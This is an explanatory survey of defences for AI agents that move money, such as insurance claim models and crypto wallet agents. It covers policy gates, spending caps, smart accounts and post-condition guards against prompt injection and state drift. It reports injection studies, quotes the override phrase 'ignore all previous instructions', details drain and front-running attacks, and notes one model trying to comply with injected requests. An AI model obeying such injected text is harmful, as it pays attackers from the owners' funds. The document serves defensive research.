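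In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) measured how often injected text changes a choice from a fixed list. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that picks one of the actions a developer has declared and reports a probability for each. It writes no text. In 510 cases adapted from an existing benchmark, Jev chose between finishing the user's task, repeating an earlier step and doing what the attacker wanted. The original attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases. When the attacks also included an order to ignore all previous instructions, none succeeded.

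Wu and Lim then let an automated attacker see the probabilities and try 24 rewrites in each case. The success rate rose to 3.5%, counting only attacks that worked in at least three of five fresh attempts. The attacker could choose from only 72 combinations of standard phrases and repetitions, so an attacker without that limit might succeed more often. An operator can at least withhold the probabilities from claimants.

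Most of the successful attacks happened when Jev only slightly preferred the safe action, or when the attacker had written most of what Jev read. In the other 468 cases, only one attack succeeded. The insurer faces both conditions, because some honest claims are borderline and a claimant writes the whole letter. The separate reader doesn't remove the claimant's influence, because the decider still relies on facts taken from the letter.

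Studies of grading show larger effects, and they resemble the insurer's problem more closely because the text's author wants a favourable verdict. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), injected instructions raised essay marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the grading prompt had no protection against injection. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) found that injected text could move scientific papers from rejection to acceptance on a scale of 0 to 35. However, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the GPT-5 family resisted such attacks much better than several others. In all these cases, the attacker wanted a score that the format already allowed.

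So a letter about a flight that landed on time can still lead the model to output PAY, with the customer's real claim number and a plausible reason code. The parser will accept the output, and the contract's range test will accept the $500. To refuse the payment, the insurer needs a rule that compares the claim with the flight record.

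## Which rules can code enforce, and where should they run?

Code can refuse a claim for a flight that landed on time by looking up the flight number in a source the claimant can't edit, without interpreting the claim letter. Other payment rules similarly compare the proposed transaction with limits, lists or records that the model can't change.

### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | What the code needs | An attack it stops | An attack it permits |
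|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of recipients | A list of payees the model can't edit | A fake invoice with the attacker's address | A needless payment to a listed payee |
| Allowlist of contracts and functions | The contract's address and the function's identifier | A deposit into an unknown contract | A ruinous trade on a permitted exchange |
| Cap per transaction | The amount, in known units | One transfer of the whole balance | Many transfers just under the cap |
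| Cap per period | A running total the model can't reset | A rapid series of small transfers | A slow drain over weeks |
| Limit on token approvals | The spender and the amount | An unlimited approval for a malicious contract | Theft of the approved amount |
| Delay on large transfers | The amount, a queue and someone who can cancel | A large theft that the owner spots in time | A theft split into sums below the threshold |
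| Agreement with independent data | A record the attacker can't influence | A claim for a flight that landed | A false claim about something the record omits |

Code that enforces an allowlist has to check the right field. The payee of a token payment appears only in the data field, so code that checks only the recipient field would let the model pay anyone in a permitted token. Allowing a specific function on an exchange can leave a similar gap, because exchange functions often take an argument for the address that receives the purchased tokens. A misled model could trade on an approved exchange and send the proceeds to a thief. The code therefore has to decode the arguments and check every one that can name a payee.

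A spending cap that counts only transfers misses token approvals. An approval lets another account, usually a contract, withdraw up to a stated amount of the owner's tokens later. Exchanges use approvals to collect the tokens that people sell. The approval itself moves no tokens, and the spender later withdraws them in its own transaction, which doesn't pass through the owner's checks. A safer rule permits approvals only for listed contracts, limits each one to the amount of the current trade, and counts it towards the spending cap. Some tokens also accept an approval as a signed message, without a transaction from the owner, so the rule has to cover everything the key signs.

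A delay works only if the model can't shorten it and the owner gets an alert through a channel the model doesn't control. An insurance customer can wait a day for a $500 payout, but a trade may no longer make sense if the price changes during the delay.

A rule that checks prices against independent data usually allows some tolerance. A wallet might refuse any trade priced more than 2% worse than a second source's price. An attacker could still take up to 2% of each trade. If both sources get their prices from the same exchange, the attacker could also distort both by moving the price there.

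### Four places to run a rule

A policy service can check the model's proposal before anyone signs it, and the signing service can check the exact transaction. On the blockchain, a smart account can check what its key holders ask it to do, and a contract can check the calls it receives.

| Place | Who can change the rule | Information available | How the model could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
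| Policy service | The operator's administrators | The proposal, customer records and outside data | By reaching the signer directly |
| Signing service | Whoever administers the signer | The exact transaction, past signatures and any records it can query | By using another key that controls the same money |
| Smart account | Whoever can upgrade the account or edit its settings | The requested call, the signature and on-chain data | By using an old token approval, or a key with power over the settings |
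| Receiving contract | Nobody if the code is fixed, otherwise whoever has administrative rights | The caller, the arguments and on-chain data | By using another function that pays out without the check |

Off-chain services have more information. The insurer's policy service can look up a customer in a private database and query an airline's records, but its contract would need an oracle to supply the same facts. Rules on the chain are harder to bypass because every payment from the contract has to run the contract's code. They still apply if a thief steals the signing key, as may have happened in Bankr's second loss, provided that key can't change the rules.

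The insurer can therefore put its detailed checks in the policy service and repeat the simple limits in the contract. A wallet agent's owner has fewer options, because the receiving contract usually belongs to someone else, such as an exchange, and its rules protect that party's funds. The smart account is then the last point at which the owner can enforce a spending limit.

### What a smart account adds

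For an ordinary account, the Ethereum network checks one signature by a fixed method. Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, a standard for smart accounts, lets each account use "arbitrary verification logic" instead. A payment takes four steps:

1. The owner or an agent puts the desired action into a "UserOperation", which includes the account's address, the call to make, a signature and the fees.
2. An operator called a bundler collects operations from many users and submits them together to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
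3. The EntryPoint calls each account's validation function, which checks the signature and any other conditions the account's developer has written.
4. The EntryPoint then has each account that accepted its operation carry out the call.

The standard lets developers add a spending limit but doesn't set one. Because the account's code interprets the signature, a developer could accept an agent's key for transfers below $50 and require the owner's key above that. The validation function can also return a start and end time, so an agent's unused operation could expire after ten minutes.

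An account that tests a daily cap only during validation may fail to enforce it, because the EntryPoint validates every operation in a batch before it executes any of them. If the account adds to the running total only during execution, two operations in the same batch could pass against the same total and together exceed the cap. Under the standard, bundlers are supposed to include only one operation per account in most cases, but an attacker could act as a bundler and ignore this rule. The account can protect itself by testing the cap again during execution.

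A companion standard, Ethereum's *ERC-7562*, restricts validation code to protect bundlers from large numbers of operations that look valid and then fail. It does not restrict the code that runs afterwards, so a rule that needs a price from another contract may have to run during execution, when it can still revert the transfer.

Ethereum's ERC-4337 also describes how to number administrative operations separately from ordinary ones. Anyone can see and use these numbers, so the account must also require a different signature for administrative operations. According to the standard, most smart accounts are expected to be upgradeable. Whoever can install new code can remove the spending limit, so the agent's key must not be able to authorise an upgrade.

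### Limited permission for a session

A user may want to give an agent a small allowance for an afternoon without handing over the account's main key. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* standardises how an app asks a wallet for such a permission. The app names a session account, a type of permission (such as an allowance in Ether) and optional rules (such as an expiry time). Once the user approves, the app can make transactions within those terms even when the user is offline. In one of the standard's examples, an app requests an allowance of 1 ETH for an hour and then uses half of it. A separate command revokes a permission early.

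MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions* says that the wallet's session account holds no tokens and exists only to request and use permissions. Anyone who stole its key would get only what remained of the allowance. But the permission in the standard's example limits the amount and the time, not the payee, so an injected instruction could make the agent send the full 1 ETH to a stranger. Wallet developers can define other types of permission, and an agent that pays known suppliers should have one that allows payments only to listed recipients.

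The standard defines the exchange between app and wallet but leaves enforcement to the wallet. An app uses its permission by calling a delegation manager contract. According to Ethereum, users must ultimately trust their wallet software to enforce the limits. The wallet may also grant something different from what the app requested. In the standard's sample exchange, the allowance granted is 65,536 times the one requested, and the expiry time is missing. Both sums are tiny and the data is only illustrative, but owners should check what the wallet granted instead of relying on the agent's request.

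### ERC-8004 does not limit spending

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for AI agents, but published descriptions of it conflict. Mao and colleagues say it provides spending limits and revocation mechanisms for agents that handle tokens, while Gong describes it as a set of agent registries.

The standard's text supports Gong. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback about them and one for independent checks of their work. It explicitly excludes payments and contains no spending limit. Its revocation function lets a client withdraw feedback but does not affect an agent's access to money. An earlier draft, from August 2025, also excluded payments (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). The version running on the Base blockchain consists of an identity registry and a reputation registry, according to Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*.

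Chainlink's *Understanding ERC-8004 Agent Identity in Web3* claims that the standard ensures only approved agents can execute specific functions. A contract could look up its caller in the registry before acting, but its developer would have to write that check. Registration is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Ethereum warns that fake clients can inflate an agent's reputation, and even an agent that deserves its good reviews can follow malicious instructions in a letter.

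### Turning a written policy into rules

Companies usually write their payment policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into code. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model for part of this translation but kept it out of the checks that run later. Their compiler has four stages:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. The model matches each clause to conditions from a fixed list and to the tools the rule should govern. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps only rules that a majority of the attempts produce.
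3. Code checks whether each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that tests them.

The third stage was essential. An instruction to authenticate a retail customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

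A rule can also run without errors and do the wrong thing. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by testing the rule on recorded conversations. It refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. An insurer could run the same test on old claims before switching a rule on.

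### 183 refusals and a gap

When the agent proposes an action, the NOMOS gate compares it with facts from tool results and the user's messages. The gate ignores the agent's own claims, so a compromised agent can't get past it by saying that the user approved a transfer. Yu and colleagues tested the gate on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. Without the gate, the standard attack succeeded in 46.5% of 288 runs and an adaptive attack in 34.7% of 144.

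With the gate, neither attack succeeded in any run. The agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 183 of the 432 runs, and the gate refused the attacker's call in all 183. The attacks had fooled the model in those runs, so the result doesn't depend on the model's resistance. Three rules were enough to block attacks with nine goals. They allowed payments only to payees the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history, accepted new passwords only from the user, and required some sign that the user had requested each change.

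Some payments caused by injections got through. One attack asked the agent to send the attacker money and include in the transfer the bank account number of the user's recent dinner companion. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent instead paid someone in the transaction history, nearly always the companion. The gate allowed these payments because the payees were known, and the rule about requested changes missed them because its code counts any payment to a known payee as requested. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, 11 of 140 runs included such payments, totaling $41,250. Most of that came from four transfers of $10,000 each in a task where the user had only asked a question.

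The attacker didn't receive this money, but a dishonest supplier who was already a known payee could write an injection to exploit the gap. Yu and colleagues think closing the gap requires a rule that ties each payment to a request for it, but they haven't tested such a rule. Transaction history is also less reliable on a blockchain, because anyone can appear in a wallet's history by sending it a tiny sum, so a wallet agent's list of known payees should include only those the owner has added.

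The gate can also block legitimate work. Without attacks, it reduced the share of completed banking tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. It refused one genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. In a test with workplace messages, the compiler had attached a rule to a field that some tools lacked, so the rule never applied to those tools. Correcting this cut executed attacks from 15 in 105 runs to none, but it also cut completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. A rule that allows only recipients the user has named works poorly when the agent has to find them by reading.

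Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, a rival system, with a model writing a new policy for each request. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of runs, all on requests that didn't state the payee's account, such as paying a bill "like last month". A policy based on such a request has no account number to enforce. NOMOS still blocked the attacker's account because its rule came from the bank's standing policy.

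### A policy gate on a live agent

AgentDojo is a simulation. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) was more realistic and tested OpenClaw on a real server with live test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The agent also had a wallet with a small balance on Solana, another public blockchain. The researchers hid most of their 169 attacks in emails, documents and web posts. The attackers' goals included transferring cryptocurrency, finding wallet secrets and disabling the server's firewall.

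Without an added defence, the attacks' success rate ranged from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against all five models, probably largely because OpenClaw passed strangers' group messages to the model with the same "user" label as the owner's instructions. A newer model might resist more of the other attacks, but OpenClaw's developers would have to correct the label.

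Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for known injection phrases and a policy gate that allows a tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person. The gate checks the tool, its arguments, the estimated cost and whether the session has already accessed secrets. It applies the strictest verdict, so adding a rule can only tighten the gate. In AESP, by contrast, one permissive policy is enough to let a payment through. Zhao and colleagues also added seven rules for this environment, including one for wallet keys and recovery phrases and another for sending local files to outside addresses.

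With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2%, or roughly 46 attacks, to 0%. But Zhao and colleagues had written the rules with these kinds of attack in mind, and they tested the defence with only one model. They also counted a call as stopped if it was waiting for human review, so the 0% figure holds only if the reviewer would have rejected every such call.

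The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. Of 899 tool calls in a set of everyday tasks, it sent eight to a person for approval and blocked one. Zhao and colleagues caution that their extra rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks. An agent that used its wallet every day would probably need approval more often.

### Twenty days to empty the contract

The insurer can now write its basic limits into the contract. Each policy covers one flight, and the payment function includes these lines, with amounts in dollars for simplicity:

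```
payee = policyholder[policy]
require(msg.sender == signer)
require(!paid[policy])
require(amount <= 500)
require(paidToday + amount <= 5000)
```

The first line takes the payee from an on-chain register of policyholders. The others require that the call comes from the signer's account, that the policy hasn't already paid out, and that the payment is within both caps. Only the owner's separate key can add policyholders or change the caps.

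Suppose the insurer has no flight data yet, and an attacker with 40 policies can make the model approve anything. He can seek 40 × $500 = $20,000, but the contract pays at most $5,000 a day, so he needs four days to collect it. In general, the most that someone with N policies can take in t days is

L(t) = min(B, D × t, N × c),

where B is the contract's balance, D is the daily cap and c is the cap per claim.

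If the attacker controls the model's output on every customer's claims, the number of policies he holds no longer limits the insurer's loss. The contract would make ten $500 payments a day, so its $100,000 would last 20 days. Most of the money would go to other customers unless the attacker held many policies or had accomplices.

The daily cap only slows this drain, which gives the insurer time to notice it. If an employee spots the payments on the third day and stops the contract, the loss is at most $15,000, but if nobody looks for three weeks, the balance is gone. The insurer needs an alert for unusual spending and someone with the authority to act on it.

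If the daily total resets at midnight, an attacker can take $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this. Either kind of cap can delay honest claims, because an attacker who submits ten false claims early uses up the day's money. A storm could also cause delays. If it cancelled the flights of 100 insured customers on the same day, the contract would take ten days to pay them all.

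Flight records prevent most of the false payments. For an ordinary claim, the model then has little to decide beyond which policy the letter matches and whether the case is odd enough to refer to an employee. The caps are still useful because flight data can be wrong. An attacker who falsified the records could take no more than $5,000 a day.

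## Do checks made before signing still hold when the transaction executes?

The insurer compares each claim with a flight record, which rarely changes between the check and the payment. A wallet agent that trades has to check less stable facts, because other people's trades move the price and a contract's administrator may be able to replace its code at any time. A trade can therefore pass every rule and still lose money when it executes a few seconds later. State drift is this change in the chain's state between the check and execution.

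### What a simulation can show

A simulation runs a transaction on a copy of the chain's current state, so software can compare the wallet's balances before and after. In an example from the Ethereum Foundation (2025), a wallet shows its user that they will send 1 ETH and receive one NFT.

Wallets need the trial run because a transaction doesn't contain its own result. A call to an exchange specifies what to sell and how much, but the exchange's code determines what comes back. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* notes that users and wallets can almost never work out by analysis alone what an arbitrary contract will do. If a fake exchange quoted a fair price but paid out only 1% of it, a simulation would reveal the shortfall. ForkLog reports that in February 2026 Vitalik Buterin called for wallets and smart contracts to build in simulation.

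A simulator can be wrong from the start because it has to guess some values that only exist once a validator assembles a block. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) found that MetaMask and Rabby, two popular wallets, set the transaction's fee rate to zero in simulations. A malicious contract could check for a zero fee rate, pay the user in the simulation, and take the user's assets on the real chain. The paper identified 26 contracts whose behaviour depended on such values. Both wallets responded by hiding simulation results for such transactions.

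State drift is harder to fix because the simulation is accurate when it runs. Hu, He and Wang tested 39 browser wallets and security tools, ten of which offered simulation. In all ten, an attacker could exploit the gap between simulation and execution. The researchers call this an inherent limitation of simulators.

### Three changes after a clean check

Suppose a wallet agent wants to swap $10,000 of a dollar token for ETH. The exchange pool holds $545,000 of the token and 218 ETH, and ETH is worth $2,500. Like many pools, it sets prices by keeping the product of its two holdings constant. The swap would raise its token holdings to $555,000, so its ETH holdings would fall to 545,000 × 218 / 555,000 = 214.07. The simulation shows the wallet receiving the other 3.93 ETH, worth $9,820.

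Pending transactions are usually public, so an attacker can find the swap and front-run it by getting his own purchase executed first. If he buys $50,000 of ETH, he gets 18.32 ETH and pushes the price up. The agent's $10,000 then buys only 3.30 ETH, worth $8,251. The attacker immediately sells his ETH for about $51,620, a profit of $1,620 before the pool's fees. Exchanges let traders set a minimum amount they will accept, which would stop this attack, but an agent influenced by hostile text may set it to zero.

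The contract can also change. Developers often keep a contract's address fixed while letting an administrator replace the code behind it. An attacker who administers an exchange pool could leave legitimate code in place during the simulation, then, before the trade executes, replace it with code that keeps the tokens. An allowlist that includes the pool's address would still permit the trade, because the address hasn't changed.

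Finally, some tokens charge a fee on every transfer, and the token's owner can change it. An attacker who owns such a token could set the fee to zero before the check and raise it to 30% afterwards. If the wallet then pays a supplier $10,000 in that token, the supplier gets $7,000 and the attacker gets $3,000. The wallet's own balance falls by $10,000, as the simulation predicted, so a check on that balance would not detect the fee.

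Thieves have used state drift against people. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered a small "Claim" payment. The victim's wallet simulated the transaction and predicted that the victim would receive a tiny amount of ETH. The thieves then changed the contract's state. The victim signed about 30 seconds later and lost 143.45 ETH, then worth about $460,895. A wallet agent that relied on the same simulation would have had no better information than the victim.

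Nobody seems to have measured how often drift harms ordinary transactions. The closest figure comes from *TxT* (Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli, 2023), which describes a tool for testing transactions in advance. *TxT* treats a test as expired once another account has sent a transaction to the same contract. In over 1.3 billion Ethereum transactions up to November 2021, 93.19% of accounts never had a test expire within 60 seconds.

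That figure may understate the risk, because it counts every account equally and the average account had received only about ten transactions. An agent is more likely to trade on a busy exchange, where a test result could be out of date in seconds. The study also left out transactions that traders send through private channels to control their order, and its definition would miss changes that reached the contract through another contract. But many of the changes it did count would have been harmless.

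### Why checking again isn't enough

A guard can shorten the gap between check and execution by repeating its check just before acting. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that does this for agents managing cloud systems, and reports tests on AWS and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The guarantee depends on those systems rejecting changes from anyone except the broker. The operator of a private cloud can arrange that, but a wallet owner can't stop strangers from using a public blockchain.

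*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a guard that reads the wallet's current balance before signing and rejects any transaction the balance can't cover. The guard then looks for the result on the chain, and if none appears in time, it reports the outcome to the agent as uncertain rather than failed. This helps prevent the agent from repeating a payment that went through. Looking for the result doesn't protect the price of a trade, because the trade is already final when the guard observes it.

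A check that runs inside the transaction avoids the gap between signing and execution. The wallet's contract can test the outcome at the end of the transaction and revert if it is bad, which is called a post-condition. No other transaction can take effect partway through, so an attacker can't change the outcome after the test. The minimum output on a swap is a simple post-condition, but it covers only one token in one trade, and the agent usually chooses the amount.

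### From a simulation to an enforceable promise

*Proof-Gated Signing*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Bravish Ghosh, describes a guard that writes its own post-conditions for the whole wallet. The agent can propose any set of calls but doesn't have the signing key. The guard has the key and handles each proposal as follows:

1. It simulates the calls and extracts their effects, including balance changes, remaining token approvals, the ownership of contracts and the amounts that known payees receive.
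2. It applies structural rules. Payments to ordinary accounts may go only to listed payees within their caps, no untrusted account may keep a token approval, the wallet must keep the contracts it owns, and tokens without a known price may not move.
3. A solver searches for any price within 0.5% of the oracle's price at which the loss would break the owner's policy. If it finds one, the guard refuses and reports that price to the agent.
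4. The guard derives post-conditions from the simulated effects. The wallet may not pay out more than in the simulation and must receive at least 99% of the simulated amount.
5. The solver tests whether every outcome allowed by those conditions would satisfy the policy. If not, the guard raises 99% to 100% and tries again, and it refuses if the test still fails.
6. The guard signs a single transaction that contains the calls and the post-conditions. The wallet's contract makes the calls, tests the conditions and reverts everything if one fails.

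The solver is a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Here the formulas describe a breach of the policy, so proving that no solution exists shows that the policy holds at every price in the band. Ghosh admits that this policy is simple enough that a short program could check it by testing only the extreme prices. He uses a solver because the same method would work for more complicated policies, such as one that limits how far several prices can move together.

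### The loss rule

The policy limits the loss on each transaction by the rule

L ≤ sV + f.

L is the value the wallet loses and V is the total value leaving it, both excluding payments to approved payees. In the tests, s was 3% and f was $25. The rule therefore lets an agent pay normal trading costs but blocks a trade that gives away a large share of its value. A session budget also limits the total of these losses to $5,000.

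In the earlier example, the agent swaps $10,000 and the simulation returns $9,820. At the oracle's prices, L is $180 and the limit is $325 (3% of $10,000, plus $25), so the swap passes. After 27 swaps like this, the wallet has lost $4,860. A 28th would bring the total to $5,040, so the guard refuses it.

The solver must also allow for errors in the prices. In the worst case, the dollar token is worth 0.5% more than the oracle reports and ETH is worth 0.5% less. The loss is then $279, below the $326.50 limit, so the swap still passes. But if the wallet accepted as little as 99% of the simulated ETH, the loss could reach $377, which is over the limit. The guard must therefore require the full simulated amount, about 3.93 ETH. When the attacker's purchase reduces the return to 3.30 ETH, the post-condition fails and the whole transaction reverts. The agent pays the network fee and keeps its $10,000.

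### What the theorem guarantees

By Ghosh's soundness theorem, if the solver has approved the post-conditions and the transaction completes, the actual balance changes satisfy the loss rule and the budget at every price in the band. The approved payees have also received at least the amounts credited to them, the approvals the guard checked are within their limits, and the wallet still owns its contracts. These guarantees hold regardless of what happened on the chain after the simulation.

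The contract tests the post-conditions in the same transaction as the calls, so a completed transaction must have met them. The solver has already proved that every outcome meeting them satisfies the policy, so a completed transaction satisfies it too. The wallet can receive more than the minimum without breaking the rule, because receiving more of a token never reduces the margin between the loss and its limit as long as s is below 100%.

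The theorem depends on several parts that it can't check.

| Trusted part | How a fault could cause a loss |
|---|---|
| The guard's code and its control of the key | An agent with the key could use the wallet's unguarded payment function |
| The wallet's contract | A programming mistake could leave a condition untested |
| The tokens the guard tracks | A dishonest token could report a false balance |
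| The price oracle | The true price could lie outside the 0.5% band |
| The owner's policy | A limit could be too generous |

The guard also doesn't track NFTs or token approvals that a key grants by signed message, so its guarantee doesn't cover them. An operator has to block or check those approvals separately.

### A test with 140 attacks

Ghosh built a small mock blockchain economy with a wallet worth about $1.85 million, then ran 260 scripted scenarios in it. Without a defence, the attacker would have profited or taken over a vault in 140 of them. The other 120 were honest. The scripts supplied the bad proposals directly, so the results don't depend on whether a particular model would fall for an injection. Ghosh measured harm by what the attacker ended up with, not by whether a transaction broke the guard's policy.

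| Defence | Attacks prevented | Honest cases passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation with policy checks | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full system | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The results by type of attack explain these totals. Each number in the next table is the number of attacks the defence prevented.

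| Attack | Cases | Allowlist | Simulation with policy checks | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker, openly or hidden in a swap | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Token approval for the attacker's contract | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fake exchange pool or fake bridge | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Transfer of the vault to the attacker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Drift: front-run trade | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
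| Drift: replaced contract | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drift: fee raised before a token sale | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drift: fee raised before a payment | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drift: front-running by an attacker who reads the post-conditions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow drain through many small losses | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

All three defences stopped the 80 ordinary attacks. Simulation failed in all 50 drift cases because the harmful change came after the simulation had run. The allowlist stopped the replaced contract only because that contract wasn't on the list. If the owner had listed the pool before the attacker replaced its code, the allowlist would have let the trade through.

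Under the full system, the wallet's contract reverted the transaction in 40 of the 50 drift cases. In ten of those 40, the attacker had raised the fee on a payment, and only the test of how much the payee received caught it. When Ghosh removed that test, all ten attacks succeeded and the attacker took 30% to 90% of each payment.

The other ten transactions executed normally. Here the attacker could read the post-conditions in the pending transaction and front-run as far as they allowed. He made between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario without a guard, but found no profitable trade with it, because he paid a 0.3% fee on both the purchase and the sale, and the wallet would accept at most 1% less than the simulated amount. In a deeper pool or one with lower fees, he might have made a profit of up to roughly 1% of what the wallet was due to receive. Loosening this tolerance lets more trades succeed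 but also increases the amount an attacker can take.

### Nine drains within the rules

All nine attacks that the full system failed to prevent were slow drains. In each, the misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps on a pool that paid slightly less than a fair price. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which the loss rule permits as a normal trading cost. The session budget stopped the swaps after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. Without a guard, the attacker would have gained between $5,700 and $10,800. In the tenth case, the guard refused the first swap because it would have lost too much.

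The budget applies to each session separately, so an attacker who misled the agent in ten sessions might take nearly $50,000. The owner could add a cap that carries over between sessions. The budget also counts the fees and price effects of honest trades as losses, so a busy agent can use it up without any attack. Ghosh suggests adjusting the budget to trading volume.

Running the allowlist and the full system together would have prevented all 140 attacks, since the allowlist stopped every slow drain. The combination would also have refused 20 of the 120 honest transactions, mostly because they used a pool that wasn't on the list. An attacker could still carry out a slow drain through a listed exchange if he could profit from trades there.

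### A model as the reviewer

An operator could also ask a second language model to review each transaction. Ghosh tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The model read the owner's task and the decoded transaction, with known accounts labelled, and answered "allow" or "deny". In a second version of the test, it also read simulation results.

The reviewer prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both versions, compared with 93.3% for the full system on the same scenarios. Its results on individual attacks differed widely between the two versions. Each number below is out of five.

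| Attack | Stopped by the reviewer alone | Stopped by the reviewer with a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker in place of the payee | 3 | 3 |
| Fake exchange pool | 1 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 |
| Front-run trade | 5 | 4 |
| Replaced contract | 3 | 0 |
| Fee raised before a token sale | 0 | 0 |

The simulation exposed the fake pool because that pool was already paying too little when the simulation ran. The attacker replaced the other pool's contract only after the simulation, so the simulation accurately showed a fair trade. The reviewer had refused three of the five trades on that second pool without the simulation, but approved all five with it. Presumably the good result outweighed its reasons for refusing, as it easily could for a human reviewer.

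With only five cases per attack, these changes are better evidence of how a simulation can mislead a reviewer than of how often it will. The model also judged transactions in batches of about 48, which an operator probably wouldn't do. But the reviewer's job was easy in one respect, because it read the decoded transaction instead of the emails and web pages that had misled the agent. A reviewer that also read those could fall for the same injection.

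The reviewer noticed some risks that the guard ignores. Without the simulation, and before any attacker had acted, it objected in all five front-running cases that the agent hadn't set a minimum price. It also refused all five honest trades that lacked a minimum. A model can therefore be a useful extra reviewer that can refuse a transaction but can't overrule the guard. It shouldn't be the only check on simple facts such as the payee's address, which the reviewer got wrong in two of five cases and code got right every time.

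### Twenty runs with real agents

Ghosh's 20 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku tested the guard on proposals from real agents instead of scripts. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange pool. Opus also declined a fake token giveaway and the request for the vault in the governance post. Haiku reported trying to comply with the last two, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked its tool calls before they reached the guard.

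The guard, like the allowlist, refused the fake-bridge deposits that both models proposed. But its loss rule would also refuse deposits to a real bridge, which takes tokens without immediately returning anything to the wallet. An owner who wants to use bridges therefore has to list the trusted ones, and the protection then depends on the accuracy of that list.

Each model attempted each task only once, and Ghosh had told the models that the chain was a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. The runs are useful mainly as examples of what an injection might lead an agent to propose.

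### Gas and delay

Checking the outcome on the chain costs money because the contract has to read balances before and after the calls. The median honest transaction used 131,000 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation) with the guard and 89,900 without it. At an ETH price of $2,500, Ghosh puts the extra cost at $0.10 to $3.08, depending on how busy the network is. That's minor for a $10,000 swap but would be too much for a $3 payment, unless the agent used a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.

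The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide, mostly for the simulation. It used a local copy of the chain, and querying a remote one would take longer. A longer delay gives the chain more time to change, which makes reverts more likely but doesn't weaken the post-conditions.

### How much the test can tell us

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% isn't an estimate of how well the guard would do against real thieves. The totals also depend on the mix of attacks he chose. If the test had included 10 drift cases instead of 50, simulation with policy checks would have prevented 81% of attacks instead of 57.9%. The results for each type of attack are more informative because they show which checks stopped which attacks.

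The contracts were simpler than real ones, the oracle's prices never changed, and the scripts caused drift in every drift scenario. Ghosh did not replay past thefts on a copy of the real Ethereum chain or measure how often real transactions drift. He considers that measurement the most valuable next step, and without it we can't say how much an average wallet would gain from post-conditions.

An independent audit of the first draft found a serious mistake. The guard had credited payments by the amount the agent intended to send, so the owner of a token with a transfer fee could take part of a payment without the guard counting it as a loss. The audit also found an incorrect headline claim and pointed out that no drift attack had been designed with knowledge of the guard. Ghosh corrected the code and added the two attacks on payments and visible post-conditions. He deserves credit for reporting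 all this, but such a mistake in a guard of only about 300 lines is a reason to expect others.

He later repeated all 1,300 scripted runs and got identical results, which shows that the software is deterministic. Nobody else seems to have replicated the results yet, because the preprint is so recent. The strongest evidence for the design is the argument behind the theorem, which readers can check without trusting the test suite.

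### Building the check into Ethereum

Other developers want Ethereum itself to support post-conditions. The Ethereum Foundation said in August 2025 that it had begun research on optional "transaction assertions". *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed version. A wallet would attach a read-only check to the end of a transaction. If the check failed, Ethereum would discard the transaction's effects but still charge the fee, because attackers could otherwise make validators work for nothing.

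The proposed check could list every balance, stored value and piece of contract code that the transaction changed. Ghosh's wallet tests only the balances and permissions that its guard lists in advance, so the proposal could extend protection to NFTs and other assets the guard doesn't track. The proposal is still a draft and depends on another proposed change to Ethereum, whereas a smart account can use Ghosh's method today.

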